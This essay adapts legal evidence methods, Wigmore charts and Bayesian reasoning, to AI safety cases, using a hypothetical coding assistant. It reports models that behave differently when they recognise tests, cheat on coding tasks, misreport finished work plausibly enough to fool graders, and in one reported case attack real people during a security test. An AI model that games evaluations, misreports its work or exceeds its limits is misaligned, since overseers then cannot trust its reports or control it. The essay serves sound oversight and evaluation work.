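# Structuring AI safety cases with methods from legal evidence analysis

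## Safety cases and the legal study of proof

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways write safety cases to persuade regulators, and themselves, that they have found and controlled the dangers. Since 2024, AI researchers and developers have been adapting the idea to advanced AI models. The evidence in an AI safety case includes test results, records of the model at work, studies of its internals and expert opinion, and engineers have no generally accepted method for deciding how much these prove together.

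Trial lawyers have much the same difficulty. Over the past century, a small number of legal scholars, and later statisticians and forensic scientists, developed two tools to deal with it. An argument chart is a diagram that shows, step by step, how each item of evidence bears on the claim to be proved. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables and arrows, with a probability table for each variable. An analyst can use it to compute the combined effect of the evidence. People who write or audit safety cases can use both tools, though they can also make mistakes with them.

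### Where safety cases come from

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. The *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* became law in August of that year. Site licences under the Act still require operators to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and to review it periodically, according to the licence conditions listed by the regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR).

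Other industries followed, often after a disaster. An explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988, and the public inquiry under Lord Cullen led to a formal requirement for safety cases offshore. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reviews practice in six British industries and notes that Cullen thought a safety case should primarily assure the operators themselves that they had been thorough, and only secondarily satisfy the regulator.

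Under the older approach, operators had to follow a set of rules. Bloomfield and Bishop (2010), in *Safety and Assurance Cases*, describe two problems with this. An operator that follows every rule has met its legal duty, so if an accident still happens, the fault seems to lie with the rules and whoever wrote them. Rules are also based on past experience, which makes them a poor guide where the technology is changing fast. Under a safety-case regime, the regulator sets a goal and the operator has to show, by whatever means suit the system, that it has met the goal. This appealed to people worried about AI, probably because there was little past experience on which to base rules.

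Over time, definitions of a safety case gave the argument more prominence. Bloomfield and Bishop's consultancy, Adelard, defined a safety case in 1998 as "a documented body of evidence" that provides a convincing argument. The UK Ministry of Defence later defined it as a structured argument supported by evidence.

The record of safety cases is mixed. Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, is the best-known critic of safety cases as a "tick-box" exercise, and Sujan and colleagues report the criticism that such bad practice contributed to accidents. They also note that there is little evidence that safety cases work as a regulatory tool. Industries have used them for half a century, which shows that the method is practical but not that it makes those industries safer.

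### Claims, arguments and evidence

Two notations dominate safety cases. The first, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), came out of Adelard's work. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. It defines evidence as an artefact, such as a set of test results, that establishes facts people can trust, and an argument as the rule that connects the evidence to the claim.

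In a hypothetical example, a company wants to deploy a coding assistant and claims in its safety case that the assistant reports honestly on its own work. As evidence, it offers a batch of test sessions in which the assistant's reports matched what it had done. The argument linking this evidence to the claim is roughly that an assistant that reports honestly in tests like these will also report honestly in use. Most of what could go wrong is in this inference from tests to use.

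The other notation, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), grew out of research at the University of York, where Tim Kelly set it out in his doctoral thesis. The *GSN Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), now defines it. GSN calls a claim a "goal" and an item of evidence a "solution", and has a separate symbol for assumptions. Adelard describes a procedure in which the user breaks each goal into sub-goals until the available evidence can support them directly, and can record the strategy that justified each split.

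Both notations resemble a scheme that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin published in 1958, in which a "warrant" links the evidence to the claim. In practice, safety cases tend to omit the warrant, and a diagram can look complete without it. Bloomfield and Bishop observed that engineers usually split up their claims very informally and seldom made the argument explicit. Feakins and colleagues find the same fault in a published template for AI, where the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests on evidence with no argument in between.

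### What AI developers argue

Much of the AI work builds on a framework that Joshua Clymer and three colleagues published in 2024, from which three kinds of argument matter most. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system cannot cause the harm in question. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have helped develop a template for inability arguments about cyberattacks. In a control argument, the developer allows that the system might be capable of harm, and might even attempt it, but claims that the safeguards around it (monitoring, restricted access, human review) would prevent the damage. The institute's researchers have also sketched a control argument. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the system could do the harm but claims that it will not, because it behaves as intended even when it has the chance to do otherwise.

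The claim about the coding assistant falls under trustworthiness arguments. These are probably the hardest to support, because the evidence has to indicate how a system would act in situations nobody has tested. Inability arguments are easier to test, but they stop holding as a developer's models become more capable.

Feakins and colleagues, writing in early 2026, note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and that the UK institute had made them a research programme in 2024. These commitments were voluntary. Developers in other industries can derive their safety requirements from established regulations and standards, but Feakins and colleagues saw no equivalent yet for the most capable AI models.

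They also criticize how AI developers have used the idea. In aerospace, they argue, an engine is safe to deploy because of engineering decisions its makers took throughout development, and tests are only part of the reason. The AI versions mostly start from a finished model and argue that it is safe because testing found nothing bad. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a different objection, which Feakins and colleagues also discuss. He thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers would do better to focus on collecting evidence. Both objections are strong against a safety case written backwards from its conclusion, but whether they apply to safety cases in general depends on whether there is a discipline that makes writing backwards difficult, or at least visible.

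### Wigmore's chart and its revival

John Henry Wigmore (1863–1943), a professor and dean of law at Northwestern University, wrote the standard American treatise on the law of evidence. That law mostly concerns what a court may hear and includes little guidance on how jurors should reason from the evidence. Wigmore came to regard such reasoning as the more important half of the subject, and in 1913 he published an article and a textbook of more than 1,000 pages on it. Both centred on what he called the Chart Method.

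*Wigmore's Chart Method* (Goodwin, 2000) reproduces part of one of Wigmore's worked examples, the murder case *Commonwealth v. Umilian* (1901). The prosecution wanted to show that Umilian had a murderous hatred of the victim, Jedrusik. There was testimony that Jedrusik had tried to stop Umilian's wedding by writing to a priest under a false name, alleging that Umilian already had a family in the old country. On the chart, this evidence leads upward to the claim of hatred. To one side Wigmore put the obvious answer that the wedding went ahead, so the grudge should have faded. To the other side he put the reply that the two men stayed in daily contact, so Umilian must have remained resentful.

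That reply depends on a belief about people in general, something like "daily contact with a man who has wronged you keeps the anger alive". A background belief about how the world works that allows an argument to take one of its steps is called a generalisation. Generalisations often go unstated, and Wigmore did not state this one. Roberts and Aitken, in *The Logic of Forensic Proof* (2014), a guide for lawyers and forensic scientists, call him "curiously lax" about generalisations in his own examples, and later users of the method have made a point of writing them down.

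The method is now almost forgotten, as is the textbook, though it reached a third edition in 1937. Part of the problem was the notation, which had twenty-two symbols just for how strong an inference seemed. Roberts and Aitken imagine a newcomer mistaking the method for a "semi-demonic parlour game".

A handful of scholars rediscovered charting in the 1980s. William Twining taught a version to postgraduates in London, then wrote a textbook with Terry Anderson, a former trial lawyer in Miami. Peter Tillers, a law professor in New York, worked with David Schum, whose background was in engineering and intelligence analysis rather than law. Schum wanted to know how people should draw conclusions from masses of evidence, for instance about threats to national security. These scholars showed that an analyst needs fewer than ten symbols. Twining estimates that at least 1,500 students have taken courses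 in the method. But Roberts and Aitken could name few if any practising lawyers who were committed to it, and found no systematic studies of its use in practice. Charting therefore has good academic backing but hardly any record in live litigation for AI safety researchers to draw on.

However good its symbols, a chart shows how the parts of an argument connect but not how strong they are. Five lines of support may be worth less than one, just as one reliable eyewitness will often outweigh five doubtful alibis. Forensic scientists brought in probability to deal with strength. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if a stated rival is true. *The Legal Concept of Evidence*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example in which the culprit has type A blood, as do the accused and half the suspect population. The match is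 then twice as probable if the accused is guilty as if he is innocent. The prior odds are the odds on the claim before anyone counts the evidence in question. Bayes' theorem combines the prior odds with the likelihood ratio, but somebody has to judge what the prior odds are.

Bayesian networks extend this to many items of evidence at once. In 2014, Roberts and Aitken described how forensic practitioners used these networks on trace evidence, with shoe marks as an extended example. The English Court of Appeal, however, had generally been hostile to Bayesian reasoning in criminal trials.

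### How a safety case differs from a trial

A few of the engineers who gave safety cases their modern structure in the 1990s drew on legal argument diagrams, including Wigmore's. A stronger reason to expect legal methods to transfer is that the two problems are alike. In both, someone has to combine very different kinds of evidence, from laboratory measurements to one person's word. Much of it comes from a party that wants a particular answer, such as a prosecutor seeking a conviction or a developer seeking to release its product. The evidence must then inform a single decision, whether to convict the defendant or whether to deploy the system.

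The differences are large, however, and two of them should worry anyone who wants to copy the legal methods wholesale.

A trial concerns one past event, and nothing the court does can change whether Umilian killed Jedrusik. A safety case concerns future behaviour, over perhaps millions of uses, by a system that may itself change. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover many of an AI model's capabilities only after training, and that a company which builds on another firm's model may find that the supplier has updated it without notice. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which is known as evaluation awareness. So an AI safety case always needs a generalisation that evidence from tests applies to actual use, and that evidence about one version applies to the next. The conclusion holds only as long as that generalisation does. A nuclear safety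 case needs periodic review, which a verdict ordinarily does not, and it is hard to see how an AI safety case could need less review than a nuclear one.

The other difference is that a trial has an opponent by design. Goodwin suggests that Wigmore could assume advocates would reason honestly because an opposing advocate is always there to point out any lapse. In his scheme, the opponent can deny what the other side asserts, explain it away, or bring new facts in support of a rival account. Nobody has that job when a developer writes a safety case. The nearest equivalent is the independent assessor, whom Bloomfield and Bishop recommend as a guard against conflicts of interest and "blinkered views". But an assessor usually examines a case that the developer has already framed, and safety cases are usually confidential, which keeps them from potential critics among the wider public. Rival explanations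 will therefore often be missing unless the author includes them.

A developer has one advantage over a court: it can often run another test when it spots a gap in its argument, whereas the chances of finding new evidence in a legal case shrink as trial approaches. The same freedom lets the developer choose which tests to run and which to skip.

### What makes a safety case auditable

With no opponent in the room, a great deal depends on whether an outsider can check the work afterwards. A safety case is auditable if an outsider can do four things with it:

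1. trace each claim to its evidence;
2. find the assumptions;
3. redo the assessment and get a similar answer;
4. see what finding would overturn the conclusion.

Charts are well suited to the first two. A properly drawn chart makes it easy to see when a claim has no evidence under it, and it marks assumptions and generalisations with their own symbols. Neither feature helps an outsider who cannot see the underlying evidence, which is one reason the usual confidentiality matters so much.

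Redoing the assessment is much harder. Roberts and Aitken acknowledge that different people will draw different charts from the same evidence, and that even one analyst would probably not draw the same chart twice. They quote Tillers and Schum's remark that a science of proof is "more like a map of the mind than a map of the world". The requirement is only a similar answer, and two different charts can lead to one, but there is no guarantee that they will. Putting numbers on the steps makes disagreement easier to locate, but it doesn't give either analyst better grounds for the numbers.

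The last requirement resembles Wigmore's aim in 1913. He wanted a method for stating why a mass of evidence persuades us, and why our conclusion "would or should have been different" if part of the evidence had been different. For the invented coding assistant, the conclusion might change if a log showed that the assistant had reported that the code passed tests it never ran.

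## Writing the claim and its rival explanations

Before drawing a chart or calculating anything, a safety case's author has to write down what the evidence is meant to prove and what might be true instead. "The assistant reports honestly on its own work" is too loose because it leaves open whether silence about a failed test counts as dishonest, how many lapses would make the claim false, and which version of the assistant the claim covers. Two assessors could disagree about such a claim without realizing that they had read it differently.

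### Ultimate, penultimate and intermediate propositions

Lawyers start from the charge. Roberts and Aitken call the statement that the prosecution must finally prove, such as "D murdered V", the ultimate probandum (Latin for "thing to be proved"). It always breaks down into several penultimate propositions. For murder, these are that V is dead, that D caused the death, that D did so intentionally, that the killing was unlawful and that D had no lawful excuse. A prosecutor who fails to prove one of them loses, however good the evidence for the rest. Intermediate propositions connect the evidence to the penultimate ones, and lawyers have to work these out themselves. Sometimes they need none. For example, if D ate V's cake, we can infer in one step that D meant to deprive V of it permanently, which is an element of theft.

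The author of a safety case has to define the elements of "acceptably safe", because no statute does so as the law does for murder. Suppose the ultimate claim is that a company can safely use the coding assistant without a person checking each report. The penultimate claims might be that the assistant rarely misreports, that the company's other checks catch most of the misreports that matter, and that nobody will change the model without testing it again. Test results support only the first of these, so an author who concludes from clean tests alone that the assistant is acceptably safe has assumed the other two.

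The wording of a claim can also affect how people understand it. Roberts and Aitken illustrate this with fifteen descriptions of one lecturer's Tuesday morning, all of which could be true together. Prosecutors and defence lawyers choose between such wordings tactically, and developers can do the same. "The assistant made no false reports in 1,000 tests" sounds much like "no grader flagged a false report in 1,000 tests", but the developer knows only that the second is true.

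A developer can also adjust the claim to fit the results, for instance by limiting it to the kinds of task the assistant did well on. Fixing the wording before seeing the results guards against this. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study of OpenAI's models, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and froze their main forecasts before inspecting the records from real use.

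### Source, activity and offence

Forensic scientists also sort propositions by level. Suppose the police find blood on a suspect's jacket. The source-level question is whether the blood came from the victim, the activity-level question is whether the suspect hit the victim, and the offence-level question is whether the suspect committed an assault. The rival explanations are, respectively, that the blood is someone else's, that the suspect gave first aid, and that he hit the victim in self-defence. A DNA match can be overwhelming evidence at source level but very weak evidence at activity level, because someone who gave first aid could easily have the victim's blood on his jacket too. The kitchen knife in the Meredith Kercher murder case raised the same difficulty, since finding a person's DNA on a knife does not establish how it got there.

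AI models have a similar set of levels.

| Forensic level | Example | Level for a model | The coding assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | The blood came from the victim | Behaviour in a test | It misreported nothing in the tests |
| Activity | The suspect hit the victim | Behaviour in use | It rarely misreports in real work |
| Offence | The suspect committed an assault | Harm | Its misreports do no unacceptable damage |

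The parallel is imperfect because blood on a jacket is a trace of the act itself, whereas testing usually happens before the model is used. The step from the first level to the second therefore depends on the generalisation that the model behaves the same way in testing and in use.

The step from use to harm needs yet another kind of evidence, because honesty tests, however many are run, can't show how much an assistant's misreports will matter. Over a million tasks, an assistant that misreports once in 1,000 tasks will produce about 1,000 misreports. These may matter little if an automatic check catches them within minutes, but a great deal if engineers rely on them when deciding to release software.

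### The coding assistant in figures

The invented example uses fixed, illustrative figures. A task is one piece of work that a user gives the assistant. A misreport is a false statement about how the task turned out, such as "all tests pass" when the assistant ran no tests.

- **Claim:** the assistant misreports the outcome of its own coding work in 1 task in 1,000.
- **Rival:** it does so in 1 task in 100.
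- **Suite A:** 600 tests, no misreports.
- **Suite B:** 400 tests by another team, no misreports.
- **Real use:** 300 transcripts, read by a reviewer who catches half of all misreports and found none.
- **Test recognition:** a 20% chance that the model recognises tests and then reports honestly in all of them, whatever it does in use.

The 20% is the assessor's probability that this model has the habit at all, not the share of tests it recognises. If the model has the habit, both suites would come out clean whether the claim or its rival is true.

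If the model has no such habit and the graders miss nothing, the rival predicts about six misreports in suite A and four in suite B. The claim predicts about one across both suites. The likelihood ratio will use this difference to measure the strength of the evidence.

The claim and the rival do not cover every possibility, since the true rate could be 1 in 300 or 1 in 20. This is legitimate because the odds form of Bayes' theorem compares two competing hypotheses, and neither has to be the negation of the other, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) explains. But the result only compares those two, so an author can make the claim look good by choosing a weak rival. If the company would already refuse to deploy the assistant at 1 in 300, then showing that the evidence favors the claim over a rival of 1 in 100 is not enough. The rival should therefore be the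 mildest failure that would change the decision.

### Wigmore's four moves and a clean test result

A rival explanation must include a rival rate and also account for the 1,000 clean tests. Wigmore's four-move scheme is useful here. The proponent asserts a fact in support of the claim, and the opponent can explain the fact away, deny it, or answer it with a rival fact. In the example, the developer asserts that suite A produced no misreports and infers that the assistant seldom misreports.

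One rival explanation is that the model detected that it was being tested. The opponent accepts that all 600 reports were honest but disputes what the developer infers from them. More tests of the same kind would not answer this objection, because a model that can detect tests would pass 6,000 of them as easily as 600. The developer would have to vary the signs that reveal a test, or study the model in real use.

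In a *denial*, the opponent disputes the result itself by arguing that the grader missed the failures. The developer can check this by planting known misreports and counting how many the grader catches. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) checked an automated cheating detector against examples they had identified by hand. They still treat its counts as lower bounds because it may miss some instances.

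Human readers also miss things. The pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, describes skimming sessions that an automated grader had flagged as cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The model had misdescribed the numbers in its own code, but its account was so plausible that the grader seemed to be wrong. Anyone who grades a coding assistant partly by reading its explanations could make the same mistake.

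An opponent can also offer a *rival fact*, such as records of failures in real use, which disputes the claim without disputing the test results. Williams and colleagues found a real case in "calculator hacking", in which a model calls its search tool superficially, as if it were a calculator. They forecast 1.7 instances per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, but the rate in use was 35.2. In the invented example, the opponent has no such fact yet, but the search for one was weak. A reviewer who catches half of all misreports is about as likely to find one in 300 transcripts as a perfect reviewer is in 150.

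Since a safety case has no built-in opponent, its author should try all three of the opponent's moves on every important item. Each move calls for a different remedy. For example, a developer who responds to a denial by adding more tests wastes the money spent on them.

### Evidence on evaluation awareness

Of the three objections, evaluation awareness has recently gained the most support. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

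The 96% figure concerns what the model considered. For a safety case, the important question is whether suspecting a test changes the model's behaviour. A shop assistant may suspect that a customer is a mystery shopper and still serve her as usual.

Anthropic has a measure that comes closer to this. Investigators use tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge scores whether awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that it did in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that estimate, an outsider cannot tell how far to discount a clean result.

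Two experiments in November 2026 changed what the model was told. peralice added one line to a coding task, saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The effect on Fable 5.2 is large, but it comes from a single task and a few days' work that peralice calls very tentative.

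In a less expected result from OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that all six models they studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's objective shifted its success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated objective was correct and in the other when it was incorrect. This may be compatible with peralice's result, since peralice's line came close to naming the objective as well as announcing a test.

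So evaluation awareness does not always make a model look better than it is. But a model's belief that nothing was real does not excuse bad behaviour. During an AISI security test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people uninvolved in the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A misreport in suite A would therefore count against the coding assistant whatever it believed at the time, while evaluators should discount a clean result.

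None of these studies yields the 20% in the example. They suggest that the newest models often recognise tests, and that the effect of this varies greatly with the model and the task. The example also simplifies by assuming that a model is perfectly honest in every test it recognises, whereas Fable 5.2 still cheated 7% of the time after peralice's hint. An assessor of a real system would have to justify a figure for that system, preferably with an experiment like peralice's on many more tasks.

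### Capabilities, tendencies and untested situations

This treatment works best for claims about tendencies. For example, "misreports in 1 task in 1,000" is a rate over a population of tasks, the rival is a different rate, and the evidence consists of counts.

Claims about capability fit this method fairly well. If a developer claims that a model cannot write a working attack on a certain kind of software, one success refutes the claim. If the model repeatedly fails, the rival explanations are that the testers used poor prompts or tools, or that the model held back. The developer can investigate these by trying harder to get the model to succeed, but must still judge how likely it is that a more skilled team would have managed it.

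The difficult claims are about situations nobody has tested, such as whether the assistant would still report honestly if an honest report would lead the company to replace it. There may be no frequencies from which to calculate a probability, but most supporters of probability in law would still assign one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their position, a probability is a degree of belief based on evidence, so it can apply to an event that happens once, and common sense and experience can supply a rough figure or an interval. Critics reply that such figures are subjective and arbitrary.

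The critics have the stronger argument where AI is concerned, at least for now. Jurors' lifetime experience of jealous and frightened people gives their rough judgements some basis, but nobody has comparable experience of how a new model behaves under pressures it has not been exposed to before. The author can still write out the claim, its rivals and the generalisations that connect the claim to the evidence, though a precise number would add nothing to them.

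### Which past cases count

Even an otherwise sound rate depends on which past cases count as similar to the present one. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. At the English trial of Sally Clark for murdering her two infant sons, the paediatrician Roy Meadow put the chance of sudden infant death in an affluent family like hers at 1 in 8,543. But by the time her second son died, her family had also already lost a baby, and the risk in such families may be higher because genetic or environmental factors can predispose a family to these deaths. The jury convicted her, and an appeal court later reversed the conviction.

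The coding assistant has the same problem. Suppose that 2% of its tasks are long, unattended jobs, and that it misreports in 1 in 20 of those but never in other tasks. Its overall rate is then 1 in 1,000, and the claim is true. But a company that uses it only for long jobs will see a misreport in about 1 in 20 of its tasks. A random sample of 300 transcripts would include about six long jobs, too few to reveal the difference. The claim should therefore name the population of tasks, and the author should ask whether the assistant behaves differently on any important part of that population. OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model after a series of incidents, and similarly concluded that evaluations should match deployment in the mix and length of runs.

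One way to get a better reference class is to draw it from real use. Williams and colleagues took conversations with an earlier model, removed its last reply and had the new model write another. The new model showed signs of test awareness about as often in these replays as in real traffic. The forecasts of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. Errors of that size might just be tolerable in the example, where the claim and its rival differ by a factor of ten, but the calculator-hacking forecast was off by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues trace only a small part of their largest errors to the choice of conversations and most to differences between the replay environment and the real one, such as how tools behaved, so a good sample of past cases is not enough if the test conditions differ.

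Overall, their forecasts for GPT-5.4 did no better than assuming its predecessor's rates would continue. The forecasts came closer than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed by half or more. They also left out traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding product, which is the traffic an assessor of a coding assistant would most want.

Developers keep users' conversations private, so outsiders have less data to work with. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The predictions were off by a factor of about three on average, which is surprisingly good for such old data. But 5% were off by a factor of more than about 11, which is larger than the gap between the claim and the rival.

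Errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of failure most closely tied to agents as for the other categories. Agents are models that carry out long tasks with tools. One of the six was "misrepresenting work completion", which is nearly the same as the accusation against the coding assistant. Sheahan and Carroll call for public collections of agents' sessions, checked against private records. Without such a collection, an outside auditor of the assistant has to rely on transcripts that the developer selected.

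## Drawing the argument chart

Once the author has a claim and some rivals, the next job is to set out how the evidence bears on them. Roberts and Aitken describe a procedure with seven steps, which they take from a textbook by Terry Anderson, David Schum and William Twining:

1. Clarify the standpoint.
2. State the ultimate claim.
3. Break it into penultimate claims.
4. Choose the main theories of the case.
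5. Record the evidence.
6. Produce a chart and a numbered key list.
7. Refine both.

The steps don't have to be done in strict order. An analyst who starts to draw usually finds that some proposition is badly worded or missing, goes back to fix it, and then redraws part of the chart. For the coding assistant, the ultimate and penultimate claims are already in place.

### Standpoint and theories of the case

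An analyst's standpoint is her role, the stage the inquiry has reached, the evidence she can get and what she wants to know. A detective in the first week of an investigation is looking for leads, whereas an appeal judge wants to know whether a conviction is safe, so they would draw different charts from the same file. A developer's engineer and an outside auditor would also draw different charts, because the engineer can still order another test and the auditor usually can't.

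Roberts and Aitken advise beginners to take the standpoint of a historian, who asks what happened. Otherwise it is easy to confuse claims that sound alike, such as "A murdered V" and "the jury properly convicted A". If the police tortured A into a truthful confession, A is guilty, but the court may still have to acquit him. The same confusion can arise in safety cases. If a company's release policy requires 1,000 clean tests, the developer can prove that the assistant meets the policy whether or not the assistant is honest in use.

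Once the claims are fixed, the analyst uses a theory of the case to narrow the search for connections between pieces of evidence. A theory of the case is a short argument about what happened and what follows from it. Checking every combination of evidence quickly becomes impossible, because *n* items form 2ⁿ − (*n* + 1) groups of two or more, which is more than 10¹⁵ groups for just fifty items. Most criminal cases have only two or three serious theories, and the textbook's advice to lawyers is to begin with the strongest one on each side.

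The developer's theory is that the assistant seldom misreports, and that this is why 1,000 tests and 300 transcripts turned up no misreports. The strongest opposing theory is that it misreports in 1 task in 100, that it recognises tests and behaves well in them, and that the transcript reviewer was unlucky. Such bad luck is plausible, because 300 transcripts would contain about three misreports at that rate, and a reviewer who catches half of them would expect to find only one or two.

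Developers will probably find the opposing theory hard to write. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have shown it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

### The key list and the symbols

The analyst records the evidence in a numbered key list of propositions and a chart of how they connect. Each proposition should make a single claim, and it keeps its number wherever it appears on the chart.

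A circle on the chart stands for an inferred proposition. A square stands for testimony, which raises the question of whether to believe the witness. Upward arrows show support leading towards the ultimate claim, and sideways arrows lead to the opponent's explanations, denials and rival facts. The letter G marks a generalisation, and A marks an assumption the analyst made for lack of information. Every line of argument must end, at the bottom of the chart, in something the analyst is entitled to rely on: evidence, a generalisation or an admitted assumption.

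Even a trivial inference can need many entries. Roberts and Aitken imagine that A asks B the time, and B looks at her wrist and replies "half-past one". Their key list for the inference from her reply to the conclusion that it was half past one has eleven propositions. For example, B must have believed what she said and formed that belief by looking at a watch. She must also be able to tell the time, nothing can have stopped her reading the watch properly, and the watch must have been right. The story contains no direct evidence for any of these. An analyst could support the last of them with the generalisation that most wristwatches keep good time, but that still assumes that B doesn't set hers fifteen minutes fast to avoid being late.

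### A chart of the coding assistant

The table below shows part of the invented example in this form. It develops only the branch about how often the assistant misreports, and the last column takes the place of the arrows.

| No. | Proposition | Kind | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A company can safely use the assistant without a person checking each report | Ultimate claim | |
| 2 | The assistant misreports in 1 task in 1,000 | Penultimate claim | Supports 1 |
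| 3 | The company's other checks catch most of the misreports that matter | Penultimate claim | Supports 1 |
| 4 | Nobody will change the model without testing it again | Penultimate claim | Supports 1 |
| 5 | The assistant misreported rarely, if at all, in the tests | Inference | Supports 2 |
| 6 | Graders flagged no misreport in the 600 tests of suite A | Evidence | Supports 5 |
| 7 | Graders flagged no misreport in the 400 tests of suite B | Evidence | Supports 5 |
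| 8 | The grader sees what matters | Generalisation | Links 6 and 7 to 5 |
| 9 | The tests resemble real use | Generalisation | Links 5 to 2 |
| 10 | The model recognises tests and is honest in them, whatever it does in use | Objection | Against 9 |
| 11 | The assistant's explanations are plausible enough to mislead a grader | Objection | Against 8 |
| 12 | The assistant misreported rarely, if at all, in the 300 transcripts | Inference | Supports 2 |
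| 13 | A reviewer found no misreport in 300 transcripts from real use | Evidence | Supports 12 |
| 14 | The reviewer catches half of all misreports | Assumption | Links 13 to 12 |
| 15 | The transcripts are typical of the work the company will give the assistant | Assumption | Links 12 to 2 |

An analyst can check a chart by reading it in both directions. Each step should make sense with "because" when read downward and with "and therefore" when read upward. For example, a downward step might read, "The assistant rarely misreports in real work because it rarely misreported in tests and the tests resemble real use."

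The chart shows things that a written summary could hide. There is no support under the claims about the company's other checks (3) and about changes to the model (4). All 1,000 tests depend on the graders (8), so a single blind spot in the graders could undermine both test suites. The transcripts come from real use, so the suspicion that the model behaves well only in tests (10) does not apply to them, which makes them more useful than their small number suggests.

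The table also needs revising. Another team ran suite B, and if that team graded its tests differently, the author should write a separate generalisation about graders for each suite. Planting known misreports among the transcripts would replace the assumption about the reviewer (14) with evidence.

### Writing out the generalisations

Generalisations often look too obvious to write down. One of Roberts and Aitken's is that people in our culture commonly wear watches on their wrists. But nurses pin watches to their uniforms, and more and more people tell the time by phone. It is hard to know in advance which obvious beliefs will matter.

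"The tests resemble real use" is too vague for anyone to check. Written out in full, it might become:

- The test tasks are of the same kinds, and in about the same proportions, as the tasks that users will set.
- Tools and files behave in the tests as they do in real work.
- The model either cannot tell that it is in a test or behaves no differently when it can.

"The grader sees what matters" also covers several beliefs:

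- A false report leaves a trace, such as a log, that the grader has in front of it.
- The grader checks that trace and does not just rely on the assistant's own account.
- The grader and the user agree on what counts as a misreport.

Any one of these could be false while the rest are true, and each can be checked in a different way. A developer could compare the mix of tasks in an afternoon, but would need an experiment to find out whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

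A generalisation can fail without anyone having thought to doubt it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* reports that, in 2026, tests the company had believed to be cut off from the internet turned out to be connected to it. Writing down "the test environment is isolated" would have given somebody a claim to check, although it would not have closed the connection.

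Anthropic also says that building alignment evaluations that accurately represent how a model behaves in deployment is an open research problem. So for now, the generalisation that tests resemble real use will usually rest partly on judgement, and its author should mark it as such.

### What the chart adds to safety-case notation

Goal Structuring Notation, the most widely used notation for safety cases, can already express much of this. *ACCESS* (2024), a paper on engineering methods for safety-critical systems, explains that a "strategy" describes the nature of the inference between a goal and its supporting goals, and that a "justification" states a rationale. An engineer could write "the tests resemble real use" in either one.

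But she doesn't have to. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a paper on using language models to review safety cases, lists assumptions and justifications as optional elements of a diagram. A justification is also a note attached to the argument, so a reader is less likely to ask what supports it. On a Wigmore-style chart, the generalisation is a numbered proposition like any other. It can have evidence beneath it, and a critic can draw an arrow against it.

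The cyber template that Feakins and colleagues criticise shows what can go wrong when a claim, in this case C2.2 (no risk of novel cyberattack), rests directly on evidence. Suppose that the evidence is a set of hacking tasks that the model failed. To get from those failures to the claim, an author would need at least three more propositions:

- The tasks cover the skills that a novel attack requires.
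- The testers got as much out of the model as an attacker could.
- A model that fails the tasks on its own would also be of no help to a skilled person.

A critic could accept every test result and still deny all of these. The claim also looks too strong, since failed tasks could at most show that the risk is low. Feakins and colleagues seem right to object to the template. Its defenders might reply that each developer will supply the argument for its own system, but a developer that copies the layout will have no box to put it in.

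According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), better practice does not require additional notations or tools, and the bigger problem is that companies treat the safety case as paperwork, often writing it after the fact, when it is prone to confirmation bias. This is largely correct, and a chart drawn the week before release would have the same problem. An engineer could put all fifteen propositions about the coding assistant into Goal Structuring Notation by making each generalisation a goal that needs support. The legal method mainly adds the habit of asking for the generalisation and the objection at every step.

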